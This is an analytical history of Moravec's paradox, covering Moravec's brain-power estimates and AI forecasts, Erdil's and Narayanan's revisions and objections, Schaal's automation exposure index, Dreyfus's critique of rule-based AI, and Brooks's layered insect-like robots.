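Moravec also tried to put a number on the brain's power. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did something similar. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. The retina's work therefore takes

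1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching all of it would take

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second. (The dimensions he gives for the retina would allow a ratio as low as 30,000, but that hardly matters in so rough an estimate.)

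Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against the 1997 chess match in which Deep Blue defeated the champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. Deep Blue's chess power was therefore about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported his estimate.

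This is a weak check, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. One tenth or one three-hundredth would have sounded as plausible as one thirtieth. The figure also fits poorly with the rest of Moravec's argument. He put human ability at general calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than a hundred-trillionth of the brain's power. If Kasparov used a thirtieth of that power for chess, he was probably relying heavily on older abilities such as recognising patterns. Chess would then be a poor example of the thin new layer of reasoning.

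Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's article, doubted that a flat, highly specialised tissue could represent the whole brain. He preferred to scale up by the number of neurons, which would make the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina and lower the estimate to 1 to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that it would go up, apparently by mistake.) His own calculation, based on the signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex, came to 10 billion MIPS, so two reasonable methods can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

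Moravec's claim that reasoning is the smaller part of the difficulty depends on how the brain divides its power between seeing, moving and thinking, which none of these totals shows. In 1984 he estimated that the whole brain was about ten times the size of its visual system. Vision would then take up a tenth of the brain, which is a lot for one sense but far less than half.

### Explaining the failures and setting a new date

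Moravec used the brain estimate to explain why AI had disappointed. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by his account the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, about enough to match an insect. Early researchers shared a few of the world's largest machines. As funding tightened and the field grew, they moved to cheaper ones, and by the mid-1980s many had their own $10,000 workstation that was no faster. After 1990 the power of their machines doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

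Moravec then used the same estimate to forecast that home computers would match the brain before 2030. He argued that AI's slow progress was no reason to expect more of the same, because the field had "marked time" for thirty years. An argument that warned others against underestimating perception had become the basis for another forecast of when AI would succeed. This is reasonable in principle, since a correct explanation of a failure should help predict when it will end, but Moravec had given a date before. The table follows his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), with the 1984 forecast added.

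| When | Operations per second to match a brain | What would provide them | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo moon programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1984 | About 10¹² | AI programs getting their share of faster hardware | About 2004 |
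| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but at one doubling every eighteen months that accounts for only ten of the roughly 45 years by which his forecast moved back. Most of the change came from Moravec giving up hope that anyone would pay for an enormous machine and deciding to wait for a cheap one. When he published his first estimate, colleagues thought it horribly pessimistic. His adviser, McCarthy, believed existing computers were already powerful enough.

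The hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. Erdil (2024) estimates in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, has roughly the raw computing power of a brain. The chip costs far more than $1,000, though. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had also expected useful household robots fairly soon. Ten years later, in the preface to his next book, he admitted that there were still none, but he renewed the forecast (Moravec, 1998). Several small companies had built cleaning and delivery robots that followed prearranged paths, but customers didn't want them.

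Robin Hanson objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that if computer power determines how fast AI advances, one could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's model of this proposal, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and spending the money on hardware brings the date forward to year 17, and keeping only ten people brings it to year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. Fast computers were then necessary but not sufficient, which is a weaker claim than his article had made.

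Hanson also noticed that chess, speech, handwriting and image analysis had improved along with hardware. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they needed so much computing, and had worked instead on problems where a program seemed to need more knowledge. Nothing showed that faster chips would supply that knowledge. Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by modeling only the conscious surface of thought. He granted that the unconscious part needed terabytes of knowledge as well as speed, but he didn't say why anyone should expect to collect that knowledge as fast as chips improve.

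### Erdil's revision

How long ago a skill evolved can't by itself explain how hard it is for machines. Communication is very old, but as Erdil points out, computers exchange information far faster than people do. He keeps Moravec's idea that evolution refined some skills more than others, but gives a different account of what it produced.

*Mind Children* describes the sensory and motor parts of the brain as holding a billion years of experience. The genome is far too small to pass on that much detail. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording their strengths at one byte each would take 100 million megabytes, or about 130,000 times the capacity of the genome. Erdil gives the genome's size as 400 megabytes, which is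 too low, but his conclusion still holds with the correct figure.

A genome can still describe a large brain with a short rule, as a knitting pattern describes a large blanket, but it can't list the connections one by one. Erdil concludes that evolution produced the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and that each person learns the rest. Moravec had made much the same point by 1998. He wrote that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of all its hundred thousand neurons, while a human brain seems to start out as regular structures that learning then shapes.

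If people learn most of what they know, one can estimate how much computing the learning takes. Erdil treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation. With 100 trillion synapses firing between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Over the billion (10⁹) seconds or so before the age of thirty, that comes to

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

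The largest AI systems already match this and learn from far more data than any person receives, so Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms, a conclusion he repeated in 2025. The brain lacks this advantage on some tasks, since even a medium-sized language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer hard questions about them.

Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be greatest in skills that are old and that helped animals survive and reproduce when they got better at them. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. The kind of reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too new. Communication is old, but he thinks it was under little selection pressure until human culture began to grow quickly, because speaking well is of little use if the listeners can't understand. He admits that the argument assumes there was still room for improvement. If evolution had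 found the best possible way to see within a few million years, the hundreds of millions of years that followed would have added nothing.

Erdil's revision makes the difficulty claim less discouraging for engineers. It implies that they need a good enough learning method and enough data, whereas the 1988 version seems to confront them with a billion years of accumulated knowledge about the world. If Erdil is right, a single improvement in method might help with many physical skills at once.

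### Differences between people as a clue

Erdil proposes a way to tell which skills evolution has refined most. When a skill matters for survival, he argues, selection leaves people with similar levels of it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they mistake a task for easy when everyone does it about equally well. If he is right, machines should tend to master a task sooner when the best people are much better at it than average people with the same training.

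The condition about training is hard to meet. One reader of Erdil's essay replied that walking seems easy only because nobody remembers the years spent learning it. Everyone practises walking and few people practise chess, so equal practice might explain the small differences in walking ability without evolution. Reading is only a few thousand years old, yet after enough schooling most adults do it quickly and without effort.

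The result also depends on what one measures. The same reader mentioned Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whom hardly anyone could equal. Another reader replied that the fastest marathon takes about two hours and an ordinary thirty-year-old could walk the distance in nine, only 4.5 times as long. An ordinary person given 4.5 times as much time to think, however, would still not beat a top chess player. But this comparison measures running by time and chess by who wins, and an ordinary person would also lose every marathon against the champion. Without a common scale for running and chess, differences between people are at best a hint of which is harder.

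### Turning the paradox into an index of jobs

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's ideas to the American labour market. The US Department of Labor keeps a database, O\*NET, that breaks more than 900 occupations into about 19,000 tasks. Schaal had three AI models score each task from 0 to 2 on how much people differ in performing it, how much training data exists, how much it depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and how large an advantage the brain's own methods give. He averaged the scores and gave an occupation's core tasks double weight.

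Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Among individual occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, while riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock ranked near the bottom.

These results show what Erdil's theory implies, but they would look much the same if the theory were false. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index, which rated whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. But AI models helped to produce both, and their agreement doesn't show that anyone has automated the work. Schaal's instructions to the models also included examples, such as debugging software as a task with plenty of data, and he acknowledges that these may have steered the answers. One model rated almost anything with "technician"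 in its name as highly exposed. The training data for all three models presumably included text about Moravec's paradox, so their answers could repeat the theory without testing it.

Schaal hopes that an index based on theory will last longer than one based on what current systems can do. His scores correlate negatively with three indices that economists and computer scientists made before large language models became common. Those researchers were also trying to identify work that machines could do easily, and a change of technology overturned much of their ranking.

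### Whether the paradox is true at all

According to Narayanan, nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would require rating a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for machines, then checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. AI researchers who say this pattern exists are considering only tasks that interest them. The invented counts in this example show how that selection could change the apparent pattern among 100 tasks.

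| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 40 tasks, such as noughts and crosses | 10 tasks, such as playing football |
| **Hard for people** | 10 tasks, such as searching millions of documents | 40 tasks, such as predicting share prices |

Of the 50 tasks that people find easy, machines find 40 easy too. Programmers solve those 40 every day without writing papers about them, and few serious researchers spend their careers on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Football is hard for machines, but it interests researchers because people show that it can be done. Searching documents is hard for people, and it interests researchers because automating it saves so much work. Someone who considers only tasks of these last two kinds is left with 20, each easy for one side and hard for the other, and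 so sees a perfect negative relationship between human and machine ability, even though the relationship across all the tasks is strongly positive.

Moravec's claim was narrower than the popular version of his paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. He compared intelligence tests and draughts with the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, all of which people can manage. Tasks that defeat both people and machines are counterexamples to the popular version, but they have no bearing on Moravec's claim and little on human-level AI. Easy perceptual tasks do matter, however. Machines have measured the brightness of pictures and read barcodes for decades, and both are perception of a sort. Anyone who compares "perception" with "reasoning" therefore has to say which examples of each they mean.

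Newell (1983) made a related complaint five years before *Mind Children*. By his account, researchers split into two camps between about 1955 and 1965. Engineers who described the world in continuous quantities worked on recognising letters, speech and images. Those who programmed with symbols worked on games, proofs and puzzles, and thought recognition intellectually shallow by comparison. Newell wrote that "a myth grew up" from this split that it was relatively easy to automate the higher reasoning functions and very difficult to automate those that people share with animals. He belonged to the symbolic camp, and he explained where the belief came from without showing that it was false. But he was right that each side chose problems that suited its tools, which makes their rates of progress hard to compare.

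Narayanan's other main objection is that reasoning was never easy for machines. In 1984 Moravec called STRIPS, the planning program written for the robot Shakey, "still unmatched". Programs like it could work out how to stack blocks because someone had given them every relevant fact and rule. They failed in open domains such as law or medicine, where nobody can list the relevant facts in advance, because they lacked common sense. Moravec had dated common sense separately in 1984, at about a million years old, but his famous 1988 passage doesn't mention it. If common sense counts as part of reasoning, the recent and supposedly easy part of intelligence becomes much larger and harder.

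That passage's claim that abstract thought is not very difficult in itself is also in tension with its claim that reasoning depends on older skills. If reasoning does depend on them, it may be a small addition for an animal that already sees and moves, but still very hard for a machine that does neither. Narayanan suspects something like this and suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn.

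Narayanan's alternative explanation is feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and find out quickly and reliably which are good. On this view, a task is easy for machines when they can check their attempts, regardless of how old the skill is. Narayanan wrote early in 2026 that reasoning good enough to replace experts in law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". AI has since settled several famous problems in mathematics, but a computer can check a proof line by line, so his explanation accounts for those successes as well as Moravec's does.

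He also warns against using the paradox for reassurance about robots. People cited computer vision as a standard example of something hard for machines until a breakthrough around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough were already available when Moravec wrote *Mind Children*. The main thing missing was the use of graphics chips to run them, and a researcher in 2011 could not have inferred that from how long ago eyesight evolved.

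### Erdil's ordering and a fair test

In December 2024 Erdil published a forecast of the order in which machines would take over different kinds of work, which people can now compare with events. He expected them to take over these kinds relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research; software engineering; writing, music and digital art; and much of what senior managers do. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to hold out longer. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in that second group, because their jobs require physical presence more than dexterity.

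Two years later, the order looks right where there is the most evidence. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, and no robot can replace a plumber. There is less evidence on management. Online merchants are among the most exposed occupations in Schaal's index, but he mentions an experiment in which Anthropic let an AI run an online shop, with mediocre but promising results. Erdil had expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, partly because there is so little data on what they do.

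The success is still weak support for the evolutionary explanation. Language models could already write useful code in 2024 and were improving quickly at mathematics, so simply extending the trend would have put those fields first. Narayanan's account of feedback leads to the same prediction for both. Erdil's reasoning relied on the supply of data as well as on evolution, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains the success.

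Moravec's 1998 ordering was bolder. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic and memorising in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He expected computers to reach the peaks in about another fifty years. Machines that hold long and often helpful conversations arrived well before machines that can tidy a kitchen, so at least the part of social interaction conducted in words was easier for computers than he thought. Erdil can explain this, since language is a recent skill with an enormous amount of text to learn from, but he was writing after chatbots had appeared.

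Even if machines mastered every reasoning task before any task of perception and action, that order would not show that perception and action make up most of the difficulty. If machines matched mathematicians in 2026 and plumbers in 2031, the gap would be five years out of seventy-five years of AI research, and it might exist because investors put more money into software. Measuring each ability's share of the difficulty requires knowing how much researchers' time, data and computing it took, as well as when machines acquired it.

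A fair test of Moravec's argument would start by drawing tasks at random from a list that AI researchers didn't write. O\*NET would cover paid work, but it leaves out most of what a small child or a parent does at home, so the test would also need tasks from diaries of ordinary days. People who know nothing about how machines perform would then rate how much perception, movement and reasoning each task needs, and how long a beginner takes to learn it. Both the sampling and the rating would have to be finished before anyone recorded which tasks machines could do.

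The sample should also include tasks for which Moravec's and Narayanan's explanations predict different results. Proving a theorem and stacking boxes both give quick, reliable feedback, while advising a couple on their divorce and repairing an old roof do not. If Moravec is right that the age of a skill matters, machines should master the proof before the boxes and the divorce advice before the roof. If Narayanan is right that feedback matters, they should master the proof and the boxes well before the other two. For the physical tasks, the testers would need to let a person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can't repair the roof with it either, the robot's hands are inadequate, and its failure doesn't show how hard the task is for AI.

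## Dreyfus and Brooks on intelligence that depends on a body

Moravec's argument is about how much of the work lies in perception and movement, and it leaves open whether a machine could reason well without them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it couldn't, because reasoning depends on abilities that explicit rules don't capture and that people have partly because they have bodies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar view, so he planned to build simple creatures that sense and move, and to add the rest later.

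### Four abilities that rules leave out

Dreyfus wrote his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to the philosopher Philip Brey (2001), RAND found him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, and asked him to assess AI research led by Newell and Simon. He reported that their programs could solve certain kinds of problem but gave no evidence of insight into intelligence. Dreyfus argued that people use four abilities that the programs lacked.

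He called one of them fringe consciousness, or marginal awareness. Someone looking for a friend in a crowd is vaguely aware of many faces without examining each one. Similarly, the whole board affects where a chess player looks, which is how the player in Dreyfus's transcript noticed an undefended rook. Newell and Simon's approach implied that the player had found the rook by a rapid unconscious search. Dreyfus asked why the player then began to work through moves slowly and deliberately, instead of continuing to search unconsciously until the best move came to mind. The change suggests that noticing the rook was a different kind of process.

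People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell and Simon had compared how a person thinking aloud and their General Problem Solver worked on the same logic problem. One rule reduces "A and B" either to A or to B. The person applied it both ways at once, apparently seeing that the two halves played the same part, while the program took a separate cycle for each. To make another program plan its proofs, Newell and Simon sorted its twelve rules into eight that change a formula substantially and four that change it only slightly. Dreyfus pointed out that people had supplied the insight by sorting the rules before the program ran.

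A third ability is tolerating ambiguity. Bar-Hillel's example was a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could work this out, because people know a practically infinite number of facts. Dreyfus added that people don't remove every ambiguity, but only as much as the purpose requires. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and quite another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, though never an exact one.

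The fourth ability, which combines the others, is grouping things by their likeness to a typical case. Someone can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne without being able to name a feature that all Cézannes share. Dreyfus contrasted this with patients who, because of brain injuries, could not recognise a triangle at a glance. They counted its sides and reasoned that a three-sided figure must be a triangle, much as a computer would, and they could not cope with everyday life.

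Dreyfus did not think that more programming would help. Someone betting on a horse can usually rely on its age, jockey and past results. Now and then the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every fact of this sort, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes be wrong where a sensible person would be right. A second program could decide which facts are relevant, but it would face the same difficulty.

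None of this requires a body. In 1965 Dreyfus thought that progress in games, problem-solving and translation would first require progress in recognising patterns, which is close to perception. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and stated what digital computers could achieve in each, so we can check his claims.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
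| Association without meaning | Learning nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Success | Programs did this by 1965 |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, elementary logic | Success | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | A little success | Machines beat the best players and proved famous conjectures |
| Informal activity | Riddles, ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | None | Machines converse fluently and recognise faces |

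Dreyfus was wrong about the last two areas because he confused a claim about programs with a claim about computers. Programs made of explicit rules did lack the four abilities, and Muehlhauser's judgement that the critique was largely correct is fair if it refers to the methods of the time. But Dreyfus also believed that no digital computer could do the work of these abilities, so AI had to wait for a different sort of machine, whose only prototype was the brain. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but said that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long.

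Neural networks later got around this by learning from examples which details distinguish one pattern from another. They ran on ordinary digital chips, and nobody needed the brain's equations. Selfridge and Neisser, whom Dreyfus quotes, had earlier written that the most important kind of learning was still missing, because no program could generate such details, or features, for itself. Dreyfus thought that this way of stating the problem hid deeper ones.

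### The argument from the body

Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, made the body central to its argument. It argued that bodily skills come with expectations that are vague but still have content. Someone reaching out to feel silk already moves their hand in a way that suits silk, and what they feel confirms or upsets the expectation as a whole. A rule-following program would instead need a list of the exact sensations to expect.

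Skills also carry over from one part of the body to another. Someone who can sign their name on paper can sign it in wet sand with a foot, using muscles that have never practised it, so what they learned can't be a list of muscle movements. Learner drivers follow rules slowly and awkwardly, then reach a point where they no longer need them. Dreyfus did not think that skilled people still follow rules but too fast to notice.

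Having a body also gives people needs, which bear most directly on the problem of the horse race. Hungry people notice the bread on a kitchen table, and tired people notice the chair. Their needs make a few facts about the kitchen stand out, so they don't have to work out which of a thousand are relevant. A computer has no such needs, so its programmers have to find another way to pick out the relevant facts, and Dreyfus thought that rules could not do it.

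These observations about people make it plausible that human thought grew out of bodily skill. That would be enough to support the claim that thinking exactly as people do depends on a body, but it wouldn't show that no other process could produce equally good answers. To show that, Dreyfus would have had to rule out every possible substitute for a body, and Deep Blue's victory shows that search can substitute for a chess player's sense of the board.

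### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Newell and Simon criticised the 1965 paper vigorously, but the longest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT. He published *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* in 1968, although some people had told him there was no point in defending Simon against defamatory charges, since others really had made false claims about AI.

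Papert complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Papert said he could have tolerated a few such errors if the rest had been more serious, and that he wrote at such length to show that there were more than a few. This is a good objection to the arguments about language and betting, where Dreyfus infers from the failure of one method, checking facts on a list, that all methods fail.

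Papert also found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess. Dreyfus had blamed the combinatorial explosion, which is much worse in chess. He more or less admitted that this was a difference of degree, but he thought it amounted in practice to a difference in kind. Computers later won at chess by search anyway, so Papert was right on this point.

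By the time the reply appeared, Dreyfus had lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. This delighted AI researchers, because Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play "even amateur chess". He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is true of the sentence they quoted, but elsewhere in the paper he did predict that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, and no person can now expect to win even one game against the best chess programs.

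The defeat was embarrassing for Dreyfus, but it had little bearing on his main argument. He had classed chess as a formal problem, and he expected computers to make at least some progress on such problems. His strongest objections concerned everyday language and common sense, and no program in 1968 came close to handling either.

### Brooks's evolutionary timetable

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) made an evolutionary argument much like Moravec's but listed more dates. The right-hand column of the table below scales them to a single day, from the first cells to the present.

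| Event | Brooks's date | Time of day |
|---|---|---|
| First single cells | 3.5 billion years ago | 00:00 |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion | 06:51 |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 20:14 |
| Insects | 450 million | 20:55 |
| Reptiles | 370 million | 21:28 |
| Mammals | 250 million | 22:17 |
| Primates | 120 million | 23:11 |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 23:53 |
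| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | One minute to midnight |
| Farming | 19,000 years ago | Half a second to midnight |
| Writing | Under 5,000 | About a tenth of a second to midnight |

Brooks inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. (Some of his dates are wrong by present estimates. Farming is about 12,000 years old and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, but correcting them only makes the human part of the day shorter.)

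Brooks considered the opposite reading of the same dates. On that reading, evolution sped up once symbols appeared, so symbols may be the key invention, and AI researchers could skip the earlier stages and start there. He replied that mobile robots programmed with symbols performed worse than his own. He argued that unless symbols develop together with the sensors and motors, they won't match what the robot can detect and do. That is a good reason not to start building a robot from its symbols, but it is a much weaker argument for a machine that only has to prove theorems, because such a machine has no sensors for its symbols to match.

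The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, suggested another explanation for the late rush. Language lets people pass on what they learn far faster than genes can pass on anything. Each generation can start from what the previous one knew, so advanced skills can accumulate quickly even if each was hard to discover. If Kirsh is right, the short history of reasoning doesn't show that reasoning is simple. It might mean that a machine needs access to the accumulated knowledge.

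### How three layers control a robot

A traditional robot of the 1970s or 1980s used its cameras to build an internal description of the room, used that description to plan a route, and carried out the plan. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the description was wrong. Brooks proposed that the robot look at the room again instead. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense the right details often enough.

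In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks made the case for this approach with a story about flight researchers from the 1890s who spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. When they return to their own time, they copy the seats and the windows. He thought AI researchers had made the same mistake by copying the conspicuous parts of human intelligence. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his complaint that nobody talked any more about replicating "the full gamut of human intelligence". Researchers had retreated to subproblems and hoped that the pieces would one day fit together, but Brooks believed that nobody understood human intelligence well enough to know what the right pieces were. In the purest form of the priority claim, he proposed building a complete creature, however simple, and making it more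 capable step by step.

His first robot, Allen, had a controller with three layers. The lowest kept it from hitting things. Sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects, and the controller treated each echo as a push away from the object. The push weakened with the square of the distance. If u is the direction of an object and d its distance, the total push is

F = −(u₁/d₁² + u₂/d₂² + …)

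and the robot moved in that direction if the total was large enough. For example, a box one metre ahead gives a backward push of 1, and a wall two metres to the left gives a push of ¼ to the right. The robot therefore backs away and drifts slightly to the right. A separate reflex stopped Allen whenever something was directly in front of it as it moved forward. With this layer alone, it sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached and then scurried away.

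The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it picked a random direction and added a push that way to the pushes from the obstacles. Suppose it adds a forward push of 2 in the example. The total is now 1 forward and ¼ to the right, so the robot moves toward the box. When the box is half a metre away, the box's push grows to 4, the total becomes 2 backward, and the robot retreats.

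The third layer made Allen explore. It used the sonar to pick out a distant place and set a heading towards it, which replaced the random direction. Because obstacles could still push the robot off this heading, the layer used the wheels to measure how far the robot had travelled and sent corrections.

A higher layer takes control by tapping into a lower layer's wire. Each layer is a network of small, simple machines that send one another messages, at most one every 0.04 seconds on any wire. A message arriving through the tap blocks the wire's original messages for two of these intervals and goes through in their place, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it breaks down, the lower layer regains control of the robot within a tenth of a second. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture because each new layer takes over the ones below it without replacing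 them.

### What the robots did

Genghis was a six-legged robot that weighed one kilogram and walked over rough ground. Brooks's team built its controller in layers, adding each ability without changing the existing network. The first layers let Genghis stand up and then walk without sensing anything. Later layers let it adjust to the ground by measuring the force on its legs, then lift its feet over obstacles, and then detect and follow people using infrared sensors. The controller did not record the position of the whole body, or even of a whole leg.

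The robot Herbert wandered around the offices at MIT and took empty soft-drink cans from people's desks. Its parts worked together without exchanging messages. A laser system found a can and drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. When sensors on the wheels registered that the robot had stopped, the arm started moving. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, so a person could also hand the robot a can.

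Brooks describes these runs vividly but gives no success rates. The robots do show that behaviour which looks purposeful can come from simple parts, none of which represents the purpose. They also needed very little computing power. The whole controller for Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that chased moving objects, fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. But the cars had only four sensors, each of which detected only whether something was near. They show how much a robot can do while perceiving very little, which is not evidence against Moravec's view that perceiving as well as a person takes enormous computing power.

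Whether the robots did without internal models is also debatable. A robot called Toto built a map of its surroundings, in which each landmark had its own small group of machines that became more active when the robot was there. Kirsh noted that the wires in all of these robots carried signals that varied with things in the world, and such signals count as representations on some definitions. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks accepted that recent robots of this type used representations, plans and goals. By then he objected to keeping them in one central place, which is a much weaker claim than his slogan about the world suggests.

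### Jigsaws, tea and coffee cups

Kirsh summarised Brooks's challenge by asking whether people carry out 97% of their activity without concepts, using control mechanisms they share with insects. He used "concept" to mean the ability to recognise a property that different things have in common and to combine it with other ideas. Someone who has the concept of red can think of a red apple or of painting a green door red.

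Kirsh agreed that people can do a surprising amount without concepts. A jigsaw puzzle takes careful looking but little reasoning. A piece either fits or doesn't, and placing one correctly never prevents another from fitting, so the player doesn't have to think ahead. He argued that Brooks's method works in situations like this, where what the creature can perceive at the moment determines what it should do next.

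It often isn't enough. Kirsh listed activities that depend on predicting what other people will do, preparing for events out of sight, following advice or a recipe, solving problems, and creating something new. Making tea for guests involves several of these. A robot like Herbert might manage the pouring and stirring, but somebody has to work out how many cups and biscuits to bring and arrange them on the tray so nothing falls on the way to the parlour.

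He also doubted that the robots' skills would transfer. A robot that finds cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny curve can't pick up a coffee cup, although to a person this is almost the same job. An engineer can add another layer for cups and another for glasses, but the robot still can't use what the objects have in common. Brooks thought that retrieving and using organised knowledge was too slow for most actions. Kirsh replied that people choose each word of a sentence from dozens of candidates in a fraction of a second.

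Kirsh said that the 97% figure depends on how one counts activities. If walking to a shop is one activity, then buying bread, returning a faulty kettle and asking about a job are three more, and human society contains an enormous number of such activities. The claim that perception and action make up most of human-level AI has the same problem, because there is no natural unit for counting abilities.

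Kirsh's examples are good evidence that insect-like control can't be the whole of human intelligence, but Brooks had never said that his existing robots were enough. He thought dismissing them for lacking higher abilities was as unfair as denying that an elephant is intelligent because it can't play chess. Kirsh and Brooks disagreed about whether adding layers would eventually produce a robot that could make tea, and in 1991 neither had the evidence to settle the question.

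### Agents without bodies

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted Brooks's demand for complete agents in real environments but denied that the environment had to be physical. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, which people and other programs constantly change and in which an agent gets immediate results from its actions. Etzioni called such agents softbots, short for software robots.

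*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the Internet Softbot, a software agent with counterparts to a robot's senses and limbs. Its "sensors" were facilities for finding files and people on the early internet, and it acted by transferring files, logging in to other computers and sending mail. If a user asks such an agent to send a report to a colleague whose address it doesn't have, it must find the address before it can finish its plan, and it may have to change the plan depending on what it finds. Etzioni's group studied this kind of problem, in which an agent plans with incomplete information and acts before its plan is complete.

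Etzioni's practical argument was that software experiments are cheap and need less specialised expertise, while research on mobile robots gets stuck on "thorny but peripheral" problems of perception and movement. Whether those problems are peripheral depends on whether the goal includes physical work.

*Intelligence without Robots* also refines the claim that intelligence depends on a body. Reasoning might need an environment to act in and learn from, but not a physical body. Brooks's arguments for looking at the world instead of relying on a stored model apply just as well to a file directory. The coding agents of 2026 work much as Etzioni's softbots did, by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results, though nobody in 1993 had a program that could write the code.

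### From insects to Cog

In 1990, Brooks gave no date for human-level AI. He said neither symbolic AI nor his own approach seemed close to it, and he listed problems his approach would have to solve soon. Nobody knew how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively, or how to automate the building of new ones.

In 1993 Brooks nevertheless began building a humanoid robot, Cog, at MIT with his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein. It had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. If he had strictly followed the evolutionary timetable, he would have built a lizard or a mouse next, but he went straight from insect-like robots to a humanlike one. The idea was that humanlike intelligence needs a humanlike body and human company, which would let Cog learn somewhat as an infant does.

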